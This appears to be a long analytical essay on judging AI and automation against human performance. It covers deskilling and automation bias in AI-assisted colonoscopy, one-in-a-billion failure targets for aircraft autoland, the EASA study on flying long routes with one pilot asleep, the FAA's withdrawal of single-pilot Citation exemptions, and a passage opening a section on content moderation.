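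To measure automation bias, researchers need to know what doctors do when the AI is wrong. In another letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an experiment in which AI made doctors more likely to mistake normal bowel lining for polyps. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* reports that doctors using AI remove 11% to 39% more polyps that turn out not to be precancerous. But in the veterans' study, doctors took no more samples of harmless tissue with AI than without it. Removing a harmless polyp isn't always automation bias, since the doctor may have looked closely and still been unsure.

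Doctors might also assume that nothing is there when the AI draws no box, or let the boxes distract them from something worse. Henry and East see signs of this in Okumura's data, in which doctors found 31 invasive cancers among 2,356 patients examined without AI and 16 among 2,356 examined with it. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura's team answers that the numbers are small and that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, too large for doctors to miss because of a few distracting boxes. Since the study did not assign patients to rooms at random, a difference between the patients seems the likelier explanation. Doctors can also trust AI too little, as the arbitrators in the British breast screening study did when they overruled most of the AI's correct calls.

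### What medicine could borrow from aviation

Airlines faced these problems decades earlier. In their reply to the letters, the Polish researchers cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that heavy automation has weakened pilots' manual flying. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026), written by doctors and Lufthansa flight safety experts, recounts how a senior pilot coined the phrase "children of the magenta line" for younger colleagues who depended on the coloured route on their displays and lacked the confidence to fly by hand.

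Ong and colleagues also describe the crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 at San Francisco in 2013. The crew relied on an automatic system to control the plane's speed and did not realise they had set it up wrongly. The plane became too slow to stay in the air. This was partly a failure to monitor the automation, so practice in manual flying might not have been enough to prevent it.

Airlines now encourage pilots to fly by hand when the weather is good and the workload is low, and European rules require 48 hours of simulator training every three years. Ong and colleagues propose similar measures for medicine. Hospitals would measure how well clinicians perform without AI, require a minimum amount of unaided practice, and sometimes switch the AI off without warning. Clinicians would also practise on simulated cases in which the AI fails. Britain's diabetic eye screening programme already benchmarks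 its human graders with regular tests.

These measurements would protect doctors' skills and give regulators an up-to-date human baseline. But a hospital would need roughly 800 unaided examinations before a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, and another 800 after it, to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. The doctors in the Polish study averaged about 42 unaided examinations each before AI was introduced and 34 after. A hospital could therefore monitor its doctors as a group but would rarely be able to tell whether a particular doctor had got worse.

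Unaided practice also means more missed adenomas if the AI works. The veterans' hospitals perform about 240,000 colonoscopies a year. If doctors did a tenth of them without AI and lost the 5-point gain, they would fail to find an adenoma in about 1,200 more patients each year. Many of those adenomas would be tiny, and a later examination might catch them. Testing doctors on recorded videos would avoid these misses, but it would not show whether they steer the camera well or stay alert through a full day of procedures.

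### When the AI is unavailable

When a hospital loses its AI for a day, it has to rely on what its doctors can still do alone. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Eric Poon, a senior doctor at Duke Health: "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable."

Average results hardly reflect this risk. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28% of patients before AI, 34% with it, and only 22% when it is later switched off. If the AI is out of service 1% of the time, the overall rate is still 33.9%, and it would fall below the original 28% only if the AI were off more than half the time. But during an outage, doctors would find adenomas in six fewer patients per hundred than they did before the hospital adopted AI. A fault in a widely used product could cause this drop at many hospitals at once.

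This matters more when people have less time to respond when the AI fails. A hospital can postpone most colonoscopies until the AI is working again, while a pilot may have seconds to take over from a failing autopilot. Where work cannot wait, regulators should supplement the AI's parity test with a minimum standard of unaided performance for the people who would have to take over. That standard should be fixed, because one based on how other doctors perform unaided would become easier to meet as their skills declined.

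Some skills may not be worth preserving. Tanner also quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon who once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he said, surgeons could deal with many of those complications without opening it. Colonoscopy has not reached that point, because doctors still have to find many sessile serrated lesions themselves, even when the AI is working normally. These flatter growths, which can also become cancerous, are hard to see, and AI did not improve their detection in the veterans' study.

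## Automatic landing: failure targets of one in a billion

If an autopilot fails during a landing in fog, pilots who cannot see the runway may be unable to land safely. In the 1960s British regulators therefore set a numerical limit on how often an automatic landing system could cause a fatal accident. Aviation authorities later extended this approach to all systems on an airliner, and now allow each kind of failure that could destroy the aircraft at most once per billion flight hours.

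### Landing in fog

After the Second World War, fog could close London's Heathrow airport for days at a time. British European Airways, based there, had several accidents landing in poor visibility. The government's Blind Landing Experimental Unit developed a system to land aircraft without the pilot having to see anything. The autopilot follows a radio beam towards the runway. Near the ground the beam's vertical guidance becomes unreliable, so the autopilot briefly holds the aircraft's attitude steady. An altimeter that bounces radio waves off the ground then triggers the flare, in which the nose comes up and the descent slows before touchdown.

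By 1959 the system was landing more accurately in all weathers than pilots did in good visibility, so it would have passed a human-parity test of accuracy. Its developers considered safety and reliability the main remaining problem before airlines could use it. Accuracy tests provide little information about either, because an autopilot can fly a perfect approach and then develop a fault that pushes the nose down 50 feet above the runway.

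Some manufacturers kept the pilot as the safeguard. *Category II Landing Approach System for Turbojet Aircraft* (Saul and Wilson, 1963) described a design for the Douglas DC-9 with a single autopilot that brought the aircraft down to 100 feet. At that height, the pilot landed if the runway was visible and otherwise climbed away. Landing in thicker fog needed equipment that kept working after a fault. The Air Registration Board, Britain's airworthiness regulator, issued requirements for automatic landing in November 1961, according to the references in *Reliability, safety and civil aviation* (Tait, 1994). *Autoland Development for the VC10* (Lumsden) gives the Board's safety limit as less than one fatal accident in ten million automatic landings.

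There is no clear evidence that the Board worked this limit out from the accident record of manual landings. Webber and Page, in a 1963 paper on the British Aircraft Corporation's One-Eleven airliner, give the limit without deriving it. They wanted safety "demonstrably as high and preferably higher" than in the low-visibility landings of the time, so they were clearly comparing automatic landing with pilots. But they do not say how often those landings ended in a fatal accident.

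A strict limit made sense because the usual alternative to landing in fog was to fly to a clearer airport or cancel the flight, which was expensive but safe. Webber and Page pointed out that a passenger worried about the weather might drive from New York to Atlantic City. Automatic landing mainly made flights more punctual, and that benefit would not have justified more deaths. Diabetic eye screening is different because many patients who don't get an AI examination get none at all.

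British European Airways' Trident airliner made the first automatic landing on a scheduled passenger flight in June 1965 and the first truly blind one in November 1966, according to the FAST Museum. In 1968 the detailed requirements still existed only as technical notes and working drafts. Mayes (1968), in *Autolanding and Safety*, attributed this to the Board's reluctance to devise arbitrary rules for something so new.

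Pilots later caught up with automatic systems to some extent. According to Brown and Gurney's *Manual landings in Category 3 conditions*, experts generally accepted for years that landing with less than 400 metres of visibility required an automatic system that could keep working after a failure. In 1989 Alaska Airlines landed a passenger jet by hand in dense fog, using a display that projected guidance into the pilot's view.

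### From one in ten million to one in a billion

Older airworthiness codes required specific design features, such as guards on chain sprockets to stop the chain jamming. Vincent (2021), in *Understanding 'one in a billion' in aircraft system safety assessments*, explains that automatic landing, and then Concorde, had too many interacting parts for such rules. Regulators instead specified a level of safety and left designers to show that they had met it. Vincent derives the general target from the accident record of the 1970s.

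| Step | Accidents |
|---|---|
| All causes, worldwide | 4 per million flight hours |
| Due to aircraft systems (a tenth of these) | 4 per 10 million |
| Goal for all systems together | Fewer than 1 per 10 million |
| Goal for each of 100 catastrophic failure conditions | Fewer than 1 per billion |

A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft, such as losing control or losing every cockpit display in cloud, whatever causes it.

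The target is absolute, but it was derived from the accident record by requiring a fourfold improvement over the equipment on existing aircraft, not over human pilots. Because equipment caused a tenth of accidents, meeting the goal would have reduced the total by only 7.5%.

Some of the inputs are rough. Vincent takes the one-tenth share as a proposition and assumes that there are 100 failure conditions. If an aircraft had 1,000 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, its systems would cause one accident per million hours, two and a half times the 1970s rate.

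The target also doesn't tighten as flying becomes safer. If the overall accident rate fell to a tenth of its 1970s level, the same calculation would give one in 10 billion. But a fixed number can't get worse, as the human baseline might in colonoscopy. Howard (1992), in *Breaking through the 10⁶ barrier*, noted that the fatal accident rate of large jets had barely improved in more than 15 years. He wanted new targets for air transport as a whole, including air traffic control and airline operations, instead of separate assessments of each part.

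The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets out the current scale in advisory circular AC 25.1309-1B, issued in August 2024. On this scale, failures with worse effects must be rarer.

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | May exceed 1 in 100,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins | 1 in 100,000 |
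| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

In addition, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

The circular describes a catastrophic failure condition as one that nobody expects to occur in the whole life of all aircraft of one type. Suppose an airliner type has 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years. The fleet would fly 90 million hours, so a condition at the limit has about a 9% chance of ever occurring. But if 100 conditions were all at the limit, they would cause nine accidents on average. The description therefore fits the aircraft as a whole only if most of the conditions are much rarer than the limit.

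The older limit of one fatal accident in ten million landings is stricter than it looks beside one in a billion. If an aircraft landed automatically after every two-hour flight, the limit would allow one fatal accident per 20 million flight hours, half the rate that the general target allows for all systems together.

### Why testing cannot show it

If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To be 95% confident that the rate is below λ, a tester needs this chance to be at most 5%, which requires

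$$T \geq \frac{-\ln 0.05}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

By the statistical rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once per billion hours requires about 3 billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to log that many. If one failure occurred in that time, the requirement would rise to about 4.7 billion hours.

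Testing was also not a practical way to show that a system met the landing limit. Hansard (1962), the record of the British parliament, reports more than 10,000 safe landings with the experimental unit's system. By the same rule, 10,000 landings without an accident show only that the risk is below about 1 in 3,300, an upper bound 3,000 times the limit. Showing that the system met the limit would have taken 30 million landings without an accident. Howard, whose company designed the autopilot for the VC10 airliner, told a conference in 1963 that nobody could ever collect a significant amount of service experience at such low failure rates.

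In 1993 two pairs of researchers applied this reasoning to software. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed that if a system has run for *T* hours without failing, and a tester starts with no other information about its failure rate, the chance that it runs for another *t* hours without failing is roughly *T*/(*T* + *t*). A billion hours without failure would therefore give only an even chance of another billion. Ricky Butler and George Finelli concluded that using several versions of a program, written by separate teams, would not reduce the testing needed, because showing that the versions fail independently would take just as much.

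### Redundancy and shared failures

Engineers instead estimate how often each part fails and calculate how often a dangerous combination of failures will occur. The Trident's autopilot had three channels, each with its own motor on the controls. If one motor pushed the wrong way, the other two held it back until a switch disconnected it.

Suppose each channel fails once in 1,000 hours and that the dangerous part of a landing lasts 30 seconds, the figure Boeing's engineers used. A single channel then has about 8.3 chances in a million of failing in those 30 seconds, 83 times the landing limit. If the channels fail independently, the chance that at least two of the three fail is about

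$$3 \times (8.3 \times 10^{-6})^2 \approx 2 \times 10^{-10}$$

or one in 5 billion, far below the limit. This makes the evidence much easier to collect, because a failure rate of one in 1,000 hours is easy to measure. McKinlay, of the company that made the Trident's autopilot, expected about two years' service by 25 to 50 aircraft to be enough to check the assumed rates.

The calculation depends heavily on the channels failing independently. If 2% of a channel's failures also disabled the other two, the risk would be about 1.7 in ten million and the design would miss its target. Utterstrom and Gannett of Boeing had doubts for this reason. The 707 had four independent electrical generating systems, yet one of the aircraft had lost all electrical power on a passenger flight. They wrote that a single mechanic or a thimbleful of aluminium chips could cause such an event, and that Boeing was becoming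 aware of "the frequent occurrence of highly improbable events".

To keep faults from spreading, the VC10's designers gave the autopilot and the equipment that checked it separate power supplies, connectors and wiring. The two also had separate air pressure sensors, so that ice or an insect could not block both. If the first autopilot disconnected, a second took over, but according to Lumsden, the jolt of the changeover often made the second one disconnect too. Needless disconnections continued despite many modifications, and in 1973 British Airways gave up automatic landing on the VC10. The aircraft also rarely needed it, since fog was uncommon at many of its destinations.

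Software needs a different kind of evidence. Copies of a program contain the same mistakes, so running a backup copy does not protect against them, and there is no reliable way to calculate how often a hidden mistake will matter. Aviation authorities therefore control how developers write the software. They assign it a level from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software whose failure has no effect on safety. At the strictest levels, developers have to trace each piece of code to a written requirement and show that their tests exercise all of it. This is good evidence of careful work, but it doesn't measure a failure rate. An airliner can therefore meet the one-in-a-billion target without anyone having shown that its software fails that rarely.

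### Why machine learning does not fit

These controls assume that people decide what a program should do and then write code to do it. A neural network that recognises runways in camera images learns from examples instead. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* how this undermines the usual evidence. Nobody can trace one of the network's millions of numerical settings to a requirement. Checking that tests exercise all the code is also useless, because almost any image exercises the whole network but shows almost nothing about how it will handle the next one.

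The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has responded with what it calls learning assurance, which covers the data and training as well as the finished software. Its guidance asks developers to:

- show that the training data are accurate and cover the conditions in which the aircraft will fly;
- test the network on separate data, including unusual and degraded inputs;
- put numerical bounds on how much worse it might do on new data;
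- show that moving it to the aircraft's computer does not change its behaviour;
- explain its outputs well enough for engineers and pilots to use them.

The numerical bounds are useful but weak by aviation's standards. Suppose a network makes no mistakes on a million independent test images. By the rule of three, its error rate is below about 3 per million images. If it analyses one image per second in flight, and errors on different images are independent, the test rules out only rates worse than about one mistake every 90 hours. Successive images are similar, so mistakes would probably cluster, and a single wrong image need not cause an accident. Still, this bound is far from one in a billion. It also holds only for conditions like those in the test. A network might learn to rely on the surroundings of particular airports, much as a chest X-ray model learned to recognise the hospital.

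According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's initial position as of 2025 was to exclude machine learning from levels A and B, which cover catastrophic and hazardous failures, and to accept only networks trained in advance on labelled examples. The FAA started with individual products, and agreed with Collins Aerospace on the evidence needed for a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude. The network is at level D, the second lowest, because the pilot can ignore a bad recommendation. Neither approach gives developers a way to certify a neural network that lands an airliner in fog by itself.

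Conventional equipment could check the network, as the VC10's monitors checked its autopilot. Howard pointed out in 1963 that when two independent systems are compared, most details of their design no longer matter for detecting a failure. If a neural network and a radio beam indicate different positions for the runway, the aircraft can climb away. But a camera system would be most useful at airports without such a beam, where this check is unavailable. A second network trained on the same images would be a poor substitute, because it might make the same mistakes.

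### Emergency landings without a pilot

A few small aircraft now have an emergency autoland system in case the pilot collapses. A passenger can activate it, and some versions activate automatically. The human baseline for this system is an incapacitated pilot, often with passengers who cannot fly.

Garmin's version has been in use since about 2020. It accounts for terrain, weather and fuel, chooses an airport and sends spoken emergency messages to air traffic control. It cannot detect whether the runway is clear, so it gives people on the ground a few minutes to prepare. After landing, it brakes and shuts down the engine, but someone else has to move the aircraft off the runway. These limitations would be hard to accept on a routine airline flight but are minor when the alternative is a crash.

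In December 2025 the system landed a King Air, a twin-engined business aircraft, and everyone on board was reported safe. A commenter in bradleybuda's forum thread, *Autoland saves King Air, everyone reported safe*, called it the first real save. One success in one attempt rules out only success rates below 5%, at 95% confidence. That would be far too little evidence for an airliner's landing system, but for passengers whose pilot is unconscious, even a system that worked half the time would be well worth having.

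The requirement is stricter for activation when nothing is wrong. Suppose that in 10 million flight hours ten pilots collapse with nobody else able to fly, and the system lands safely nine times in ten, saving nine aircraft. If it also took control needlessly 90 times in the same period, and the pilots could not override it, it would crash about nine aircraft that would otherwise have landed safely. A regulator can therefore accept a modest success rate in emergencies while setting a much stricter limit on unwanted activations that the pilot cannot stop.

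### Could the target keep out systems that are safer than pilots?

Suppose pilots' mistakes in some task cause one fatal accident per 10 million flight hours, and an AI doing the same task would cause one per 100 million. Over a billion hours, the pilots would cause 100 fatal accidents and the AI ten. But the AI's accident rate would still be ten times the one-in-a-billion limit, so a regulator who applied the limit strictly would reject the AI and allow 90 more fatal accidents.

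The rules are inconsistent because they count a mistake against the aircraft's equipment if an AI makes it but not if a pilot does. Moving a task from a person to a machine therefore subjects it to a failure limit that the person never had to meet. European regulators have instead asked for a comparison with today's crews when the proposal is to remove one of an airliner's two pilots.

The objection is much weaker in practice because it depends on already knowing how safe the AI is. Showing by testing alone that the AI in the example causes fewer than one accident per 100 million hours would take 300 million hours without an accident, and showing that it is at least as safe as the pilots would take 30 million. Testing for human parity would therefore take a hundredth of the hours needed for a target of one in a billion, but 1,000 aircraft would still need ten years to fly them.

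Developers can avoid much of this difficulty if the AI only advises or warns. If a warning system fails to warn of a danger, the pilot is usually no worse off than without it, so the system can qualify for a less demanding level. It could prevent many accidents without meeting the limit for catastrophic failures. This holds only if pilots keep looking for the danger themselves, and experience with automation suggests that some will stop.

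The engineers of the 1960s dealt with the shortage of evidence by planning to use automatic landing first in fair weather, when pilots could see the runway and take over, and then in thicker fog as they gained experience. A learned system could enter service the same way, gathering flying hours while its failures were still survivable. However, a major update to the network could make much of the earlier record irrelevant.

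## Replacing the second pilot: an equivalence test that was not passed

Airliners on long flights carry extra pilots so that some can rest while two stay at the controls. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed using only two pilots on these flights. One would fly alone for up to two and a half hours at a time during the cruise, with more automation than today, while the other slept. The industry calls this extended minimum-crew operations, and it could eventually lead to airliners with a single pilot for the whole flight.

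European rules require two pilots at the controls of any commercial jet. EASA has said that new rules must ensure at least an equivalent level of safety. In aviation, this means showing that a new design or way of operating is as safe as the one it replaces, in this case that one pilot with a set of machines is as safe as two pilots. Meeting the one-in-a-billion limit cannot show this, because the limit covers equipment failures and not the mistakes that one pilot catches for another.

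*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Zon and Roelen, 2025) describes a study commissioned by EASA and led by NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre. The researchers divided today's two-pilot flying into scenarios, such as an engine failure or a sick passenger, and asked what would change in each if one pilot were asleep. They drew on published research, industry interviews, a pilot survey with 6,300 respondents, and two simulator experiments.

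### Two small experiments

For the first experiment in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia”*, Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025) wanted 20 pilots to fly an Airbus A320 simulator, but in ten months they could recruit only ten, who formed five crews. The pilots arrived at three in the morning after less than four hours' sleep. In two crews, the captain flew alone for 150 minutes while the copilot slept in the next seat. In the other three, the captain had to wake the copilot after about 67 minutes because the destination airport had closed, and an engine caught fire three minutes later.

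The crews with a newly woken copilot pressed the engine fire button after 1.0 minutes on average, compared with 0.9 minutes for crews whose copilot had been awake for an hour. But one of the three newly woken copilots did not feel fit to act, so the captain did both jobs. All three crews dealt with the fire, but this is weak evidence, because even if such crews failed 63% of the time, three in a row would succeed about one time in 20.

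The captain may have been a bigger problem than the copilot. Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while flying alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. The short night and a ban on coffee probably contributed. Fischer and colleagues had no comparison group in which both pilots stayed awake, so they could not tell how much of the fatigue came from being alone.

Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, tested 18 pilots in nine crews in an Airbus A350 simulator. Each crew flew one flight on which a passenger's illness worsened over the Atlantic and another on which both hydraulic systems failed. When each emergency began, the captain was supposedly asleep but actually waiting in a briefing room or at a coffee bar. The experiment therefore tested the effects of separating the pilots, but not of waking one up.

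In eight of the 18 flights, the copilot chose a diversion airport before the captain was back on duty. By the researchers' count, crews later corrected four of these choices. One copilot picked Lisbon after overlooking a notice about the airport, and realised the mistake only while briefing the captain. But in another crew, a captain who was already back in his seat also overlooked a notice about Lisbon. Without crews who stayed together throughout to compare with, nobody can say how many such mistakes a second pilot would have prevented.

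### What the second pilot does

| Function | Two pilots at the controls | One pilot asleep |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing that a pilot is incapacitated | About 90 seconds on average | Less accurate sensors, or occasional checks by cabin crew |
| Checking decisions | The other pilot checks them | Software checks some predictable tasks, and the pilot checks the rest alone |
| Sharing work after a failure | Help is immediate | Autopilot and guided checklists help until the other pilot is ready |
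| Taking over | Immediate | The woken pilot may be impaired for up to 35 minutes |

The 90-second figure comes from a 1971 study that simulated subtle incapacitation and found that detection took between 30 seconds and four minutes. Such episodes seem fairly common. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) estimates from the survey that pilots notice one in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, or in about one of every 200 periods of 150 minutes. The survey did not define subtle incapacitation, and the answers probably include severe fatigue.

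No existing device detects every kind of incapacitation. Cameras can measure how far a pilot's eyelids have closed, but sunglasses or changing light may interfere with the measurement. Pilots are unlikely to agree to wear sensors that record heart or brain activity. If cabin crew checked the cockpit every 15 minutes, they would find a collapsed pilot after seven and a half minutes on average, five times as long as a second pilot takes. They might also miss subtler problems, and many cargo flights have no cabin crew.

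Another option is a button that the pilot must press when prompted, like the devices that check whether train drivers are alert. To detect a collapse within 90 seconds on average, the system would have to prompt the pilot every three minutes, or about 50 times in 150 minutes. If a healthy pilot missed 1% of the prompts, about four in ten 150-minute periods would include at least one false alarm, and each could wake the other pilot.

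Requiring a match to the 90 seconds may be stricter than safety requires. During cruise the autopilot keeps flying, so a delay of several minutes does no harm unless something else goes wrong. Delay is much more dangerous near the ground, but under this proposal both pilots would be at the controls for take-off and landing.

Roelen and van Droogenbroeck cite American records from the 1980s to show what happens without a second pilot. On scheduled airline flights, the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely after all 51 recorded incapacitations. On charter and similar commercial flights there were 32 incapacitations and 32 deaths, all on flights with one pilot. This is good evidence for having a second pilot on board, but weaker evidence about a second pilot who is asleep nearby. Lone pilots who fainted briefly and recovered may be missing from the records.

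Cross-checking is harder to replace. During the hydraulic failure, one copilot flying alone switched off the autopilot by accident and noticed only because an alarm sounded. The alarm did what a colleague would have done, but no alarm sounds when a pilot overlooks a notice about an airport. Pilots in the experiment suggested software that would recommend airports based on the weather and the aircraft's condition. Zon and Roelen found no solution that would cover every decision.

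Mental workload during the hydraulic failure varied widely among the nine lone pilots. Three rated it at 8 or more out of 10, while another rated it close to zero. Several pilots said the task would have been much harder in an older, less automated aircraft, so a finding of equivalence for the A350 might not apply to other airliners.

A sleeping pilot is slow to provide backup. Published research suggests that grogginess after waking, called sleep inertia, can last up to 35 minutes. In the A350 experiment, captains were told to only observe and be briefed for 15 minutes after the copilot called them, but in 11 of the 18 flights they did not fully comply. Waiting for the captain can also be dangerous. After the aircraft lost both hydraulic systems, one copilot kept flying towards Iceland until the captain was back on duty, which took the aircraft further from airports in Britain.

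A sudden loss of cabin pressure allows much less time. At 35,000 feet, people can typically act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds, and in that time the sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand the danger and put on a mask. A more ordinary problem is that healthy pilots go to the toilet about every two hours, while the pilot flying might have to stay seated for two and a half.

However, two pilots at the controls are not always both alert. European rules already let one of them nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes. Many respondents to the survey had fallen asleep themselves or seen a colleague do so. Planned sleep might leave crews better rested for landing, but the study could not determine whether it would.

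### Not demonstrated, but not proved unsafe

In June 2025 Zon and Roelen concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated". They did not find that flying with one pilot asleep would cause more accidents. The simulator experiments were not designed to measure accident risk and were far too small to do so.

The conclusion rests partly on evidence against the current proposal and partly on missing information. Current sensors detect incapacitation less well than a colleague does, and nothing fully replaces a second pilot's cross-checking. Manufacturers said that their aircraft would monitor the lone pilot, but had not provided details of the monitoring systems or of those that would help a returning pilot catch up, so the researchers could not estimate how well these would work. EASA limits its conclusion to the current cockpit design.

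The study also compared one pilot with two mainly scenario by scenario, while EASA's test concerns overall safety. An arrangement could be worse at detecting incapacitation and still be as safe overall if new automation prevented enough other accidents. One example of such automation is the study's assumption that suitable aircraft would descend automatically after losing cabin pressure. The study did not have the data needed to work out the overall effect, namely how often each situation arises and how often it ends badly.

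Because so much was unknown, the outcome depended on who had the burden of proof. EASA put it on those who wanted to remove the second pilot from the controls. If opponents had been required to prove that the change was dangerous, EASA would probably have allowed it on the same evidence.

Putting the burden on manufacturers makes sense here because they know how their systems work and can pay for tests. Delay also does little harm to safety, since airliners with two pilots already have very few accidents. Zon and Roelen did not even expect airlines to save money unless regulators relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours.

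Manufacturers argue that cockpits are already automated enough for one pilot to handle long stretches of the cruise, if training and procedures change. One manufacturer suggested having cabin crew check on the pilot regularly to guard against drowsiness. Pilots' unions reply that people contribute more to safety than accident records show.

### Rescues that nobody records

An accident report describes what the pilots did wrong. If pilots notice a fault and land normally, there may be no report. Counting only accidents therefore makes pilots look less useful than they are, and an AI might match their error rate without matching their ability to prevent accidents.

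Holbrook, a NASA researcher, tried to show how large this omission might be. From 2007 to 2016, airlines worldwide made about 244 million jet flights and had 388 accidents. Holbrook assumed that human error contributed to 80% of the accidents, and that pilots dealt with an aircraft malfunction on 20% of the flights without one. The ratio of interventions to accidents involving human error is then

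$$\frac{0.20 \times 243{,}999{,}612}{0.80 \times 388} \approx \frac{48.8\text{ million}}{310} \approx 157{,}000$$

In *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), ALPA, the main North American pilots' union, presents this as pilots intervening "to keep flights safe" 157,000 times for every such accident. BALPA, the British pilots' union, uses the same figure and argues that the true number is higher.

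Holbrook calls the calculation a thought experiment. Its result depends little on the 80%, since lowering that figure to 60% would only raise the ratio to about 210,000. It depends more on the 20%, which comes from observations of crews on ordinary flights, and applying that figure to airlines worldwide is a guess. If the true share were 2%, the ratio would fall to about 15,700. The 20% could also be too low, because it leaves out flights on which pilots dealt with bad weather or someone else's mistake but had no malfunction.

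A bigger problem is that many malfunctions are minor, so a pilot who deals with one has not necessarily prevented an accident. If one intervention in 10,000 prevented an accident, pilots prevented about 4,900 accidents in those ten years, or 16 for every one to which human error contributed. If it was one in a million, they prevented only 49. Pilots prevented as many accidents as human error contributed to if the share was one in 157,000, and nobody knows whether the true share is higher or lower.

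Even with a reliable count of rescues, we would not know how many depended on a second pilot being awake during the cruise. Suppose pilots prevented 4,900 accidents and 1% of those rescues needed the second pilot. Letting that pilot sleep would then have added about 49 accidents to the 388, an increase of about an eighth. The estimate of 157,000 is therefore a good reason to study what pilots do on normal flights, but it can't show whether one pilot is enough.

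### Forty years of single-pilot Citations

In 1984 the US FAA began granting exemptions that let one pilot, without any new AI, fly some Cessna Citation business jets whose certificates require two. In September 2026 it decided to end the exemptions. According to *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026), the decision affects roughly 1,250 aircraft.

The FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) gives several reasons for the rescission. Over 18 years, these jets, when flown by one pilot, had about twice the accident rate of other Citations certified for a single pilot. The FAA held that this undermined the legal condition for an exemption, which is that it must provide an equivalent level of safety or not adversely affect safety. A review begun in 2024 also found incomplete training records and improper pilot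 checks, some with falsified records. The FAA withdrew or refused to extend the exemptions of 13 of the 14 training providers in one category.

The notice also mentions a crash in May 2025 that killed six people on board. An examiner had improperly checked the pilot six months earlier, although investigators have not yet determined the cause of the crash. The training providers held the exemptions but had no continuing contact with the pilots who relied on them, so a pilot might not know that an exemption had ended.

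The accident figures do not isolate the effect of the second pilot. A direct test would compare the exempted jets flown by one pilot with the same jets flown by two, but the FAA compared them with other models flown by one. It also calculated the rate per aircraft rather than per flight hour. If the exempted jets each flew twice as many hours as the others, the hourly rates would be the same, and if they flew fewer hours than the others, the gap would be larger than the FAA's figures show. Poor training could also explain part of the gap.

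The FAA reversed the burden of proof in 1984, when it granted the first exemption partly because no data specifically showed that flying Citations with one pilot was less safe. It expected the exemption to supply data on the question, but four decades later its published case still lacked a direct comparison between one pilot and two. Allowing a new operation in order to learn how safe it is works only if someone records the crew, the hours flown and the accidents from the start.

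Two groups representing business aviation and Citation pilots questioned the decision and asked for the data (Ryan, *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions*, 2026). They then sought a 90-day delay and a joint working group (Ryan, *Pilot Groups Seek 90-Day Pause on Citation Exemptions*, 2026). In October, FAA head Bryan Bedford said that extra training and changes to the aircraft could be worth considering (Ryan, *Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path*, 2026). Bedford agreed to keep talking but said the decision rested on years of data (AIN, *Bedford Agrees To Continue Cessna Citation Single-pilot Discussion*, 2026).

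### Testing the technology with two pilots

EASA has turned to improving two-pilot cockpits, and its 2025 safety plan concentrates on developing advanced cockpit technology and introducing it in today's operations. In the longer term, EASA envisions a "Smart Cockpit" that reduces workload and monitors pilots' alertness. It will consider smaller crews only if data from normal two-pilot flights show that the technology improves safety.

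This approach could test incapacitation monitoring fairly, because the device and a colleague would be watching the same pilot. At the survey's rate of two noticed episodes per 1,000 flight hours, 50,000 hours would provide about 100 cases, which seventeen airliners each flying 3,000 hours a year could collect in a year. However, the colleague's judgement could not be the only reference standard, because colleagues miss some episodes too.

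Flights with two pilots awake cannot show how tired or bored a pilot becomes when flying alone, or how well the other pilot performs after being woken. Answering those questions would take larger simulator experiments in which one pilot really sleeps, some crews fly at night, and both pilots stay at the controls in a comparison group.

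## Content moderation: matching human moderators when the right answer is disputed

Social media companies prohibit hate speech, harassment and other harmful content, but people who apply the same rule to the same post often reach different verdicts. Whether a post is hate speech is much harder to settle than whether a lump is cancer, which a biopsy can usually confirm, or whether an aircraft has crashed, which nobody disputes. A platform that wants its AI to make no more errors than human moderators must therefore first decide whose verdicts to treat as correct.

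### How a platform decides on a post

The platform writes a rule, and software scores each new post for how likely it is to break that rule. Depending on the score, the platform may remove the post, show it to fewer people, send it to a human moderator or leave it alone. Users can report posts that the software did not flag, and they can usually appeal if the platform removes their own posts. A few disputed cases from Facebook and Instagram go on to the Oversight Board, which their owner, Meta, set up to review its decisions.

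Moderators see a small and unusual share of posts, so their error rate is hard to compare with the software's. Suppose software decides 900 clear cases and gets 2% of them wrong, while moderators decide 100 ambiguous ones and get 20% wrong. The software's error rate is a tenth of the moderators', but if it would get 30% of the ambiguous cases wrong, the platform is right to leave those to people. A fair test would have both judge the same posts.

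The company can also change what counts as correct. Meta loosened its hate speech rules in January 2025, so a removal that was right in December could be wrong a few weeks later. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) also attributes much of a measured rise in nudity, violence and bullying to changes in how the company trained its reviewers and organised their work, which led them to label the samples differently.

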